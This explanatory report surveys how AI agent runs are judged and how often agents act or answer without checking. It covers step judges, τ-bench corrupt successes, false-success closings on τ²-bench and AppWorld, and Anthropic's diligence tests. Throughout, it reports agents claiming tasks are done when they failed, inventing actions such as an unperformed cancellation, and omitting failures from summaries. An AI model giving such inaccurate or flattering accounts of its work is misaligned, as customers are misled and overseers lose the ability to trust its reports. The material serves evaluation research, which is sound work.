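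The step judge caught all 50 skipped checks and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. Its task was fairly easy, though, because the prompt stated the eligibility rule and gave "refunding without confirming eligibility" as an example of a fault. A judge might do worse with a check that the prompt doesn't mention. With only 100 clean runs tested, the false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

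A program with eight fixed rules also caught every skipped check without a false alarm, and cost almost nothing to run. It missed all the runs where the agent reread the order instead of reading the policy, because none of its rules covered that fault. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of calls. It caught all 50 of these faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed. This is the usual weakness of matching a reference sequence, and a reason to use a judge for faults that are hard to state as a rule.

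### Seeing the steps and checking them

The two judges differed in both their instructions and what they could see. To separate these effects, Mohammadi gave the same model every step but told it to judge only the reply. It still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount, and none of the matching runs without the fault. Seeing the steps was therefore enough to catch a skipped check. The instructions mattered more for less obvious faults. This judge flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had read the order twice, while the judge told to check each step flagged all 50.

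Showing the judge the agent's steps didn't make it compare the reply with the evidence. In one run, the agent ended its reply with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no observation mentioned a subscription. The step judge reviewed all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. The program used four invented promises. The judge caught one, a voucher offered as an apology, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Even if a judge reliably finds missing checks before an action, catching unsupported claims may therefore require a separate prompt or judge.

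A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest detection rate in the study, at 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

Both models are much weaker than today's best models, and a stronger one might examine the reply more carefully. But a stronger judge that sees only the reply would be no better at detecting a skipped check that leaves the reply unchanged, because its input would be the same whether or not the agent ran the check.

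### How natural faults differ

Each constructed fault breaks one rule at one step, while a real agent may make several related mistakes. The program also created equal numbers of each type of fault, so the test set can't show how common skipped checks are.

The edits can leave unnatural clues, too. When the program changed the amount of a refund, it kept the script's original reply, so the amount in the reply no longer matched the amount in the refund call. A judge that saw the steps could have noticed the mismatch. This clue doesn't explain the result for skipped checks, because the judge also caught all 25 skipped checks where the amounts matched.

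To see which faults occur naturally, Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5-14B as the agent on 60 cases. The rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. As the step judge, the same model flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 constructed early stops. The seven it missed ended with replies that read like a resolution, whereas the constructed early stops ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter.

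None of the 13 was a refund without an eligibility check. However, in 17 of the runs that the rules passed, the agent escalated the case without checking eligibility. The procedure requires the agent to check eligibility before a refund and to escalate when the customer isn't eligible, but it doesn't clearly require the check before an escalation. The step judge passed at least 13 of these 17 runs. Whether it was right to pass them depends on how one reads the procedure, a problem that doesn't arise with a constructed fault.

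### Judging against the evidence collected so far

Kim and colleagues' method, TRACE, needs no reference path. Code stores each tool call, with its input and output, in an "evidence bank". At each step, a judge compares the agent's stated reasoning with the evidence from earlier steps, and labels the reasoning a hallucination if the evidence doesn't support it. In run B, the bank is empty when the agent decides to refund order 4821, so a statement that the parcel has arrived would fail. The same statement would pass if the agent had read either the return status or the carrier's tracking page.

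The definition is strict because it also counts facts the model knows from training, so an agent that named Canberra as Australia's capital without a lookup would fail. TRACE may be too lenient in another respect, because an agent that writes "I'll issue the refund now" without checking the return status has stated no fact for the judge to reject.

To test the method, Kim and colleagues took correct trajectories from a benchmark, varied the order of calls where the task allowed it, and inserted flaws. They compared TRACE with a judge that read the whole trajectory without an evidence bank. With TRACE, the share of steps labelled correctly for hallucination rose from 89.0% to 96.0% when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge and from 89.7% to 95.2% with Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change with o3-mini (94.7%). An evidence bank seems to help some models more than others. These figures combine missed hallucinations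 with false alarms, so they don't measure how many unsupported statements each judge caught.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge with tools can inspect the files or database directly instead of relying on the trajectory. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without this access on 516 labelled trajectories from 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state so the judge could examine it.

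| Judge model | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Access to tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored every judge without them, including the best, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. GPT-5 mini's gain depended heavily on the kind of task, with 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks.

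Most of these labels record whether the agent produced the right result, so the gains are mainly evidence about how well judges assess outcomes. A judge that read the return status could detect that the refund in run C was wrong, but it would need the log to find the missing check in runs B and D.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge of this kind while the agent is still working. The agent does long tasks on a desktop computer, mostly by writing code. When it declares a task finished, a separate model called the finish gate receives only the task's wording and access to the machine. The gate doesn't see the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident but false report can't influence it. If the gate rejects the result, the agent has to fix the problem and try again, up to three times. In one case, the agent had to import 14 calendar events, and the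 gate found only eight in the calendar.

In a benchmark of 108 tasks, results from 105 reached the gate. It ultimately rejected nine, eight of them correctly, but passed 68 of the 76 results that fell short of full marks. Yang and colleagues judged that only 14 of those 68 had the kind of problem the gate was meant to catch, such as a file saved in the wrong place. Most of the others contained wrong values or reasoning errors. When the gate read the same sources as the agent and interpreted them the same way, it reached the same wrong answer. Hiding the agent's account from the gate prevents that account from swaying the verdict, but doesn't make the gate's mistakes independent of the agent's.

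The gate still seems to help. The agent fully completed 26.9% of tasks with it and 23.1% without it, a difference of only four tasks. But like any judge without a log, the gate can't detect a skipped check when the result is correct.

### When part of the trajectory is missing

Even a judge that receives a trajectory may not get all of it. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested whether correct verdicts survive when software hides some of the steps. They took trajectories from four benchmarks and changed only what the judge could see, in three ways:

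- **Combined actions:** one high-level action replaced several tool calls and their results.
- **Delegation:** the record presented part of the work as a sub-agent's and left out its steps.
- **Compaction:** a marker replaced the earlier history, while recent steps stayed visible.

Across seven models and four ways of judging, the judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when the software combined actions, 30.9% when it used delegation and 20.3% when it used compaction. The compaction test used a marker, which hides more than a good summary would, so real compaction may cause a smaller loss.

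When a log combined several actions into one entry, judges that gave a direct verdict changed 15.8% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones and gave no verdict in another 0.7% of cases. Judges that first had to list the evidence and decide whether it was sufficient gave wrong verdicts in 10.6% of cases and no verdict in 24.0%. The direct judges lost fewer correct verdicts overall, but the others were more cautious. If a log records a status lookup and a refund as the single entry "processed the return", a judge can't tell whether the agent read the status before issuing the refund, so the right verdict is "unknown".

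Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared this with two simpler remedies. Asking the judge again with the same incomplete record recovered 23–33% of lost verdicts, and adding only the names and order of the hidden actions recovered 34–54%. Adding the full steps, with their arguments and results, recovered 74–83%. A trace that keeps only tool names, as OpenTelemetry's defaults do, is therefore a poor basis for a judge's verdict.

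### How to validate a judge

Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with people's, but people may disagree with one another. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 records of tool use and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.877. Model judges' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled errors in trajectories reached a kappa of only 0.472 with each other, and a model's average agreement with them was slightly higher, at 0.538. When people disagree this much, the criterion probably needs clearer wording before anyone uses it to test a judge. In the sensible procedure that *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes, evaluators draw a planned sample, compare the human labels with one another, and only then compare the judge's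 labels on the same sample.

Evaluators should measure a judge's errors separately for each criterion, because a single average would hide differences between criteria. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong in 13–16% of cases on criteria such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

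For a skipped check, the evaluator needs the detection rate d, the share of runs without the check that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of runs with the check that it flags. Mohammadi's method offers a way to measure both: take runs that include the check, make copies without it, and have the judge assess each pair. If agents really skip the check in a share p of runs, the judge should flag a share

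q = p × d + (1 − p) × f

and so

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of skipped checks and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. If it flags 10% of an agent's runs, the estimated share with a skipped check is (10 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 6%. If the judge sees only the reply, and skipping the check leaves the reply unchanged, it flags runs with and without the check at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, so the share can't be estimated no matter how many runs are judged.

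A judge's error rates on one agent's runs may not hold for another's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on the runs the judge reads, and recommends auditing a random sample from the agent under test. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. On an existing dataset, its judge correctly cleared 65.4% of the runs that the majority of five annotators had labeled as free of violations. In a new audit of runs from the benchmark's own tests, the judge correctly cleared 90.5% of the runs without a violation. The benchmark used the rates from the new audit to adjust its scores.

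Evaluators also need to keep the same version of the judge, including the prompt and the software that runs the model. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with the same model and prompt but a newer version of that software. Its verdict changed on 111 of 400 runs, and the share of skipped eligibility checks it flagged fell from 74% to no more than 26%. The step judge's verdict changed on only eight runs. After any update, evaluators can rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled trajectories before comparing new scores with old ones.

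Running a judge several times on the same case can show where its verdicts vary, so that a person can review those cases. Repetition is less useful for correcting the judge's mistakes. When Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the step judge, the cost tripled with no measurable gain in accuracy. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three verdicts were passes.

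## How often do agents act or answer without checking?

Several research groups have measured how often agents act on facts they never read or make claims that don't match the environment. Their rates range from zero to over 75%, partly because they count different faults in different sets of runs. Interpreting a rate therefore requires knowing what the researchers counted as a fault and which runs or calls they included in the total.

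### Corrupt success on τ-bench

In τ-bench's simulated shop and airline, an agent passes mainly by leaving the database in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how agents reach that state. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in four trials of each task, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. GPT-5 was also the judge and received the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript.

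The judge compares what the agent observed, said and did in four ways:

| What the judge compares | Question | Name of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results and messages | Did the agent report the data accurately? | Data faithfulness |
| Policy and messages | Did the agent state the rules correctly? | Policy faithfulness |
| Policy and actions | Did the agent follow the rules? | Policy compliance |
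| Messages and actions | Did the agent do what it said it did? | Execution consistency |

Two further tests ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each test gives a run 1 or 0. Cao and colleagues then multiply the benchmark's own score U, also 1 or 0, by all six results:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

One violation anywhere in a successful run therefore reduces its score to zero. The last column of the table shows the share of successes lost this way.

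| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate after the six tests | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

This is where the paper gets its main result, that 27–78% of reported successes are corrupt. Corrupt successes make up 16–52% of all runs. Applying the six tests also changes the ranking, since Mistral beats Kimi on retail tasks before the tests are applied but loses to it afterwards. The chance that all four trials of a task succeed falls to between 2% and 24%.

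### How many of these were missing checks?

The definition covers much more than skipped checks. An agent that reads everything it should and makes the right change still fails if it leaves one of the customer's questions unanswered. Skipping a required check is one of three kinds of policy-compliance error. The other two are carrying out a forbidden action and making a forbidden decision, such as offering compensation to a customer who doesn't qualify.

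Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks. They counted all policy-compliance errors together, so their count is an upper limit on the missing required checks in these runs. The first row below is calculated from the published rates, and one run can appear in both of the last two rows.

| Airline runs | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | About 120 | About 96 | About 81 |
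| Corrupt successes | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| With a policy-compliance error | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| With a data-faithfulness error | 2 | 8 | 27 |

The judge noticed a skipped required check in at most 13 of GPT-5's roughly 120 successes, or 11%. The upper limits for Kimi and Mistral are about 15% and 28%. The true figures are probably lower, because most of the published examples are forbidden actions or offers, such as changing a flight's destination or cancelling for a reason the policy doesn't accept, rather than skipped checks.

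Data-faithfulness errors can also include claims made without checking. In one run, Mistral gave a customer a flight number and a $20 price that no tool had returned. But the category also includes cases where an agent checked and then misreported the result. For example, Kimi read that a flight left at 23:00 and told the customer it left at 5 p.m.

GPT-5 made a similar mistake with a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. It read her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but still called her a Gold member in the summary it wrote when transferring her to a human. The benchmark passed the run because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, and a rule that required only the lookup would have passed it too.

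A manual reading of the 131 flagged runs confirmed 94–95% of the judge's verdicts. This is good evidence that most of those runs were corrupt, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 had the lowest share of corrupt runs, but the judge was also GPT-5, and a check of flagged runs can't rule out that it was lenient with GPT-5's other runs.

### Flaws in the benchmark

τ-bench itself caused some of the odd results. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency asks the agent to cancel a ticket, which the policy doesn't allow. GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change the date or add insurance, but offered to book a new flight for $186. The customer agreed, but the simulator put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so GPT-5 had no turn to make the booking.

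The run passed because the database was unchanged. If GPT-5 had made the promised booking, the run would have failed, even though the policy allows new bookings. (GPT-5 had also transferred the customer after she refused a transfer, so the run contained a real violation as well.)

Cao and colleagues identify three flaws here. The task's designers had not considered a new booking as a possible outcome. The benchmark's criteria contradicted each other, because its written assertions required only that the old reservation stay as it was, while its database comparison rejected any change. And the simulator ended the conversation too early, which turned an expected failure into an accidental success. The same kind of early ending explains 4 of the 14 corrupt successes in which Mistral seemed to promise an action and not carry it out. Cao and colleagues found few such cases, but an evaluator who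 reads only the judge's labels would blame the agent for them.

### False success on τ²-bench

Corrupt successes are runs that the benchmark marked as passed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs that the benchmark marked as failed even though the agent told the customer the job was done, so no run can belong to both groups.

The data came from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases claiming completion, such as "all set", and for phrases admitting failure or handing the customer over. It labelled a run a false success if it found only phrases claiming completion. It found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

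| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The same 616 runs are 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The 36% describes how agents behave once they have failed, while the 6% is closer to what a shop would want to know, which is how likely its next customer is to get a false report. Agents can rank differently on the two rates. For example, an agent that fails 10% of its tasks and misreports half of those failures gives a false report in 5% of runs, while one that fails 40% and misreports a fifth of them does so in 8%.

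The share of failures also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the reasoning Advani read, Qwen often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect the state, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only 15 false successes in those tasks and no second set of tasks with this feature.

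These labels depend only on the closing message and the final score, so they don't show whether the agent checked anything. If an agent correctly cancels a reservation, says so, and fails the task because it forgot a second request, the program may still label this a false success. Advani had 100 of the false-success labels checked by hand, and 92% were confirmed.

The rate was much higher on AppWorld. Some of its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so no one has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) said "success". The models were much older, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani also left out 3,120 runs with no entry and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The 75.8% is therefore a share of the failed runs in which the agent judged its own work, not of all AppWorld runs.

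Many of the false successes in AppWorld included plenty of read calls. The strongest signs of a false success were repeated reads, such as fetching a list of payments several times, with no change to the state before the agent declared the task complete. Counting read calls would have made these agents look careful, even though they had failed to make the change or to notice that they hadn't made it.

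Model judges were poor at finding false successes. Advani measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success, where 50% is guessing. None of five judges exceeded 65% on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, regardless of what had happened. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it had not seen in training. If a company could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would find 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

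### Failed runs in which the agent lacked a fact

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that made a change that went wrong had already seen the information they needed. This question is closer to the precondition rule. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items. An agent that places the order without opening the cart buys those as well.

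They call the information "incomplete" if the agent never obtained something the write required, and "overlooked" if the agent had it and acted against it. In the refund example, the information is incomplete in run B and overlooked in run C. They took 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding, cleaning and putting away an object.

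| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 11 of 30 (37%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Overlooked | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Other | 9 of 30 (30%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

Jiang and colleagues assign one main cause to each run, so a run with ten writes and one missing read counts once, even though they describe these cases as failed writes. The samples are also small. With 11 cases in 30, the true share among AppWorld failures could plausibly range from about 22% to 54%.

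The labels for AppWorld are more informative than those for ALFWorld. In AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and decided whether the agent had failed to make the relevant read call or had assumed a detail it never saw, such as a field called `card_id` when the real name was `payment_card_id`. In ALFWorld, a script counted a run as incomplete if the agent never saw the object it needed, or saw only one when it needed two. The script would give the same label to an agent that searched cupboards until it ran out of steps and an agent that didn't search at all.

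Two patterns recurred among the incomplete runs. In one, the agent found the right note or document but didn't open it, and wrote code based on a guess about its format. In the other, the agent used only the tools it already knew. When a user asked an agent to delete a payment card from every app, the agent deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it. An evaluator looking for a read before the write could miss this second mistake, because the agent may have read everything it needed for the deletion it made, even though it never opened the other apps.

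ACCORD, the remedy that gives the paper its name, has two parts. First, the main agent is prompted to explore the environment and inspect content instead of guessing. Second, another agent checks the environment too. In AppWorld, this second agent pauses each proposed write, reviews earlier observations, and makes read-only calls to fill any gaps. It then either approves the write or rejects it and points to evidence that the main agent should consider. If it can't tell whether the write is correct, it approves it. In ALFWorld, the second agent instead adds a report on the current state before the main agent chooses its action.

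The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with ACCORD.

| Model | AppWorld, ordinary tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% | 70.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% | 80.7% → 88.1% |

Much of the gain came from the prompt. On the harder AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini reached 60.4% with the prompt alone, so the second agent added only 2.2 of the 20.6 points gained. On the ordinary tasks, the second agent added 6.0 of the 14.3 points. The timing of the reads also seems to matter. When the only added instruction was to survey the environment at the start, completion on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that facts collected at the start may be buried many steps back when the agent needs them,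 and that it isn't yet clear at the start which facts the task will require.

When GPT-5-mini reviewed and refined its own writes without consulting the environment, it completed 60.1% of the ordinary tasks, fewer than with no review. ACCORD's gains are therefore less likely to have come simply from giving the model more attempts. With ACCORD, GPT-5-mini had made an average of 13.2 read calls by its second write, compared with 8.0 without it. Each write also requires more model calls, because the second agent makes its own.

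### Calls that assume something false

Coding agents leave clearer evidence of unchecked assumptions, because a command that refers to a missing file usually fails. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, call such a command a hallucinated tool call. Let φ(a) be everything that a proposed action a assumes about the environment, and let s be the state just before the action. The false assumptions are

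H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : p is false in s }

The call is hallucinated if this set contains any assumptions. In one example, an agent tries to import `env` from a module that contains only `Env`. In another, it gives a search command the line numbers 100 and 1200, but the tool treats 100 as a file name, and no such file exists.

Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a framework for coding agents, on real programming issues. They selected these from a public collection of 80,036 runs, keeping one failed and one resolved run per issue where both existed. They used rules and error messages to find candidates, and two people then compared each candidate with the state of the files at that moment.

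| | Failed runs | Resolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Runs with a hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Hallucinated calls per affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Tool calls per run | About 30 | About 16 |
| Hallucinated share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published totals. Failed and resolved runs differ less in these rows than in the percentages of runs. Failed runs are nearly twice as long, which gives an agent more chances to make a false assumption. The 14-point gap between 46.6% and 32.3% is therefore weak evidence that false assumptions cause failures.

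About 43% of the hallucinated calls involved files and folders, and 42% involved Python modules, packages or the names inside them. An agent could have checked many of these by listing a folder or searching a file.

Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with a failed command to measure how long agents took to run what they had intended. Agents that recovered took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens, the units of text that models process. In the other 30.3% of episodes, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and eventually failed the task. The episodes exclude errors from the agent's file editor, which account for about half of all hallucinated calls.

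A hallucinated call is not quite the same as a missing check. If an agent guesses a file name and the file exists, the call doesn't count as hallucinated, even though the agent never looked. The measure therefore misses lucky guesses, just as outcome evaluation misses run B. It can also count a call that serves as a check. A programmer who wants to know whether a package is installed may try to import it. If the import fails, the programmer has learned the answer with little effort, but the call can still count as hallucinated because it assumed the package was there.

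The researchers' program, also called StateMirror, is designed to catch these calls before they run. It extracts the assumptions from a command and checks them against the actual files, without using a language model. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94.0% of its warnings were correct and it caught 72.2% of the hallucinated calls, with a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds. In a live test on 79 tasks, it cut the agent's working time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, and the agent resolved about as many tasks as before.

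ACCORD raised task completion, while StateMirror mainly saved time. One likely reason is that the calls StateMirror stops would have returned an error anyway, whereas an order for a cart with three unwanted items would still go through.

### Anthropic's tests of diligence

Developers also test their own models for skipped checks. OpenAI, for example, has a test for superficial browser use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report released with the model in May, describes four tests of how thoroughly the model investigates and how honestly it reports what it finds.

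The "lazy investigation" test comes closest to measuring whether a model checks before it answers. Anthropic's researchers wrote small, deliberately misleading codebases. In one, a function silently limits the size of a value it receives, and the researchers asked the model what the value would be after another function passed it along. The model can find the limit by following the code through several files, but it gets the answer wrong if it guesses from the functions' names. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25% of the time.

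The test scores only the answer, but because the obvious guess is always wrong, a correct answer is good evidence that the model read the code. A model might also open every file and still answer wrongly because it followed the logic incorrectly, so the 25% rate of wrong answers doesn't measure how often models skipped reading the code.

The "Overconfidence" test uses a command-line tool that the model has not seen in training. In one version, the model can't look the tool up and should say that it doesn't know the command. In the other, the user quotes a slightly incorrect command from a colleague, and the model should use its tools to check the command instead of agreeing. Opus 4.8 had near-perfect scores on both versions, which Anthropic describes as more than a tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

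The other two tests mainly examine how a model handles a fact it already has. In "Uncritically reporting flawed results", the model analyses data with code that handles bad values unreasonably, for example by replacing broken measurements with zero. In the most common failure, a model noticed the problem but still reported the distorted figure. Opus 4.8 never reported a false figure. In "Code summary honesty", the researchers gave the model a transcript of unfinished or faulty programming work, presented it as the model's own, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold reduction, though the figures differ by a factor of about 7.5.

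A separate test covers cases where the model can't check. It has two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for it. In the other, the user refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment they forgot to include. The model fails if it invents the output or the missing material. Opus 4.8 had the best score of the Claude models tested on missing tools. On missing references, it scored below Mythos Preview and slightly below Opus 4.7, although the margins of error overlapped.

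Anthropic warns that its four diligence tests are "toy" evaluations and much shorter than the sessions in which these faults are most likely. The system card also presents five examples from real work, taken from problems that Anthropic's staff flagged before the release in a sample of about 5,600 sessions with Opus 4.8. It labels two of them "Cheap verification skipped", which means stating an easily checked guess as fact.

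In one of these, a user asked for an indicator in the Claude app showing the language selected for dictation. Opus 4.8 added it to the main chat but left it out of the Claude Code screen, saying that this screen had no language setting. It repeated the decision in its final summary. When the user asked why it had skipped that screen, Opus 4.8 read the code and found that dictation there did use a language.

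The same model scored perfectly on "Lazy investigation", where the question was about the code itself. In the dictation task, the fact it didn't check was a side issue that determined how much work the task required. A model may thoroughly investigate a question that a user asks, yet fail to check a guess that its own plan depends on. We can't calculate a rate from the two examples, because staff flagged the problems by hand and Anthropic chose the examples to show where the model falls short of the company's researchers.

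Scores from Opus 4.8 may not describe Anthropic's current models, since Claude Opus 5.5 improves on Claude Opus 5 in coding and other agentic work, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but still have limits. Longer tasks would help with the main weakness of the earlier diligence tests.

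### From failed runs to all runs

These studies are good evidence that agents can get a passing score despite unsupported actions and claims, and that they often have the right fact and act against it. The studies also suggest that prompting an agent to look just before it makes a change can prevent some failures. They don't support a single figure for how often agents skip checks. Even within one study, the rate can depend heavily on the model and the environment, as the rate of false success does.

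The measured rate can depend as much on which runs are counted as on which agent is tested. Researchers often start with failed runs because faults are easier to find there, but a fault that causes failures will be more common in those runs than in runs overall. Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 refunds and skips the status check in 100 of them. The parcel has arrived in 90% of cases, so 10 of the 100 unchecked refunds are wrong. Of the 900 checked refunds, 1% go wrong for some other reason, which adds 9 more. The agent therefore skipped the check in 10 of the 19 failed runs, or 53%, but in only 10% of all runs.

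| | Failed | Succeeded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check skipped | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Check made | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Share with the check skipped | 53% | 9% | 10% |

A researcher who read only the 19 failures would find a skipped check in 53% of them, about five times the overall rate. The researcher would also miss 90 of the 100 skipped checks, because those runs succeeded. In general, if a share m of runs skip the check, and these fail at rate a while the others fail at rate b, the share among failures is

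m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

This equals m only if a and b are the same. It can also be too low. Suppose an agent skips checks in 100 of 1,000 runs, mostly on easy tasks, and 5% of those runs fail. It checks carefully in the other 900, mostly on hard tasks, and 30% of those fail. Then 5 unchecked runs and 270 checked runs fail, so fewer than 2% of failures include a skipped check, even though 10% of all runs do.

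The ACCORD counts cover only failed runs, so at best they give a minimum rate for all runs. GPT-5-mini failed 36% of AppWorld's ordinary tasks and 58% of the harder ones. If 37% of those failures were incomplete, between 13% and 21% of all its runs failed mainly for that reason. Any successful runs in which the agent guessed correctly would add to that share.

Shan and colleagues looked at both successful and failed runs, which allows a better estimate. They found a hallucinated call in 32.3% of successful runs and 46.6% of failed runs. The overall rate was 43.9%, but 81% of the runs in their sample had failed. For an agent that resolves 70% of its tasks, the same two rates would give 0.7 × 32.3% + 0.3 × 46.6%, or about 37%. This assumes that the agent's successes and failures resemble those in the sample, which becomes less likely as models and tasks change.

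Missing-context tests can have a similar bias. Anthropic built its set of prompts about missing tools from cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had invented an answer. Opus 4.6 therefore looks worse on that set than it would on randomly chosen prompts, and part of any later model's lead over it comes from how Anthropic chose the prompts.

To estimate how often agents skip checks in ordinary use, evaluators can pick runs at random before they know the outcomes. If failures are rare and reading transcripts takes a lot of work, they can sample failed and successful runs separately and weight each group by its share of all runs. Measures from everyday logs, such as the file reads per edit counted in an analysis of Claude Code sessions, also need careful interpretation. A change in the mix of tasks can shift the rate even if the agent checks as carefully as before.

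## Do fewer file reads per edit show that a coding agent has become less careful?

Reads per edit became well known in spring 2026, during a dispute about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* (2026) quotes her saying that her team had noticed a decline since February and had searched months of logs to find out why. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes similar complaints on X, GitHub and Reddit.

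Ben Vanik posted the full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), and described the data as his own, though commentaries such as *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) credit Laurenzo with the log analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, the model being criticized, wrote the report. In a closing note, Claude credits "Ben" with building the analysis software and asks Anthropic to restore the model's ability to think.

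The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April. Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the report concludes that the model "stopped reading code before modifying it".

### What the two measures count

Reads per edit is the number of calls to Claude Code's Read tool divided by the number of calls to its Edit tool over the same period. The other measure is the share of edits to files that the agent had not read in its "recent tool history". The report doesn't specify how far back this history goes.

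| Period | Reads per edit | Edits without a recent read | Share of edits | All edits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 72 | 6.2% | About 1,160 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 3,476 | 24.2% | About 14,400 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 5,028 | 33.7% | About 14,900 |

Based on the report's percentages, the agent's read calls roughly quadrupled, from about 7,600 in the first period to 30,000 in the last. Its edits rose nearly thirteenfold.

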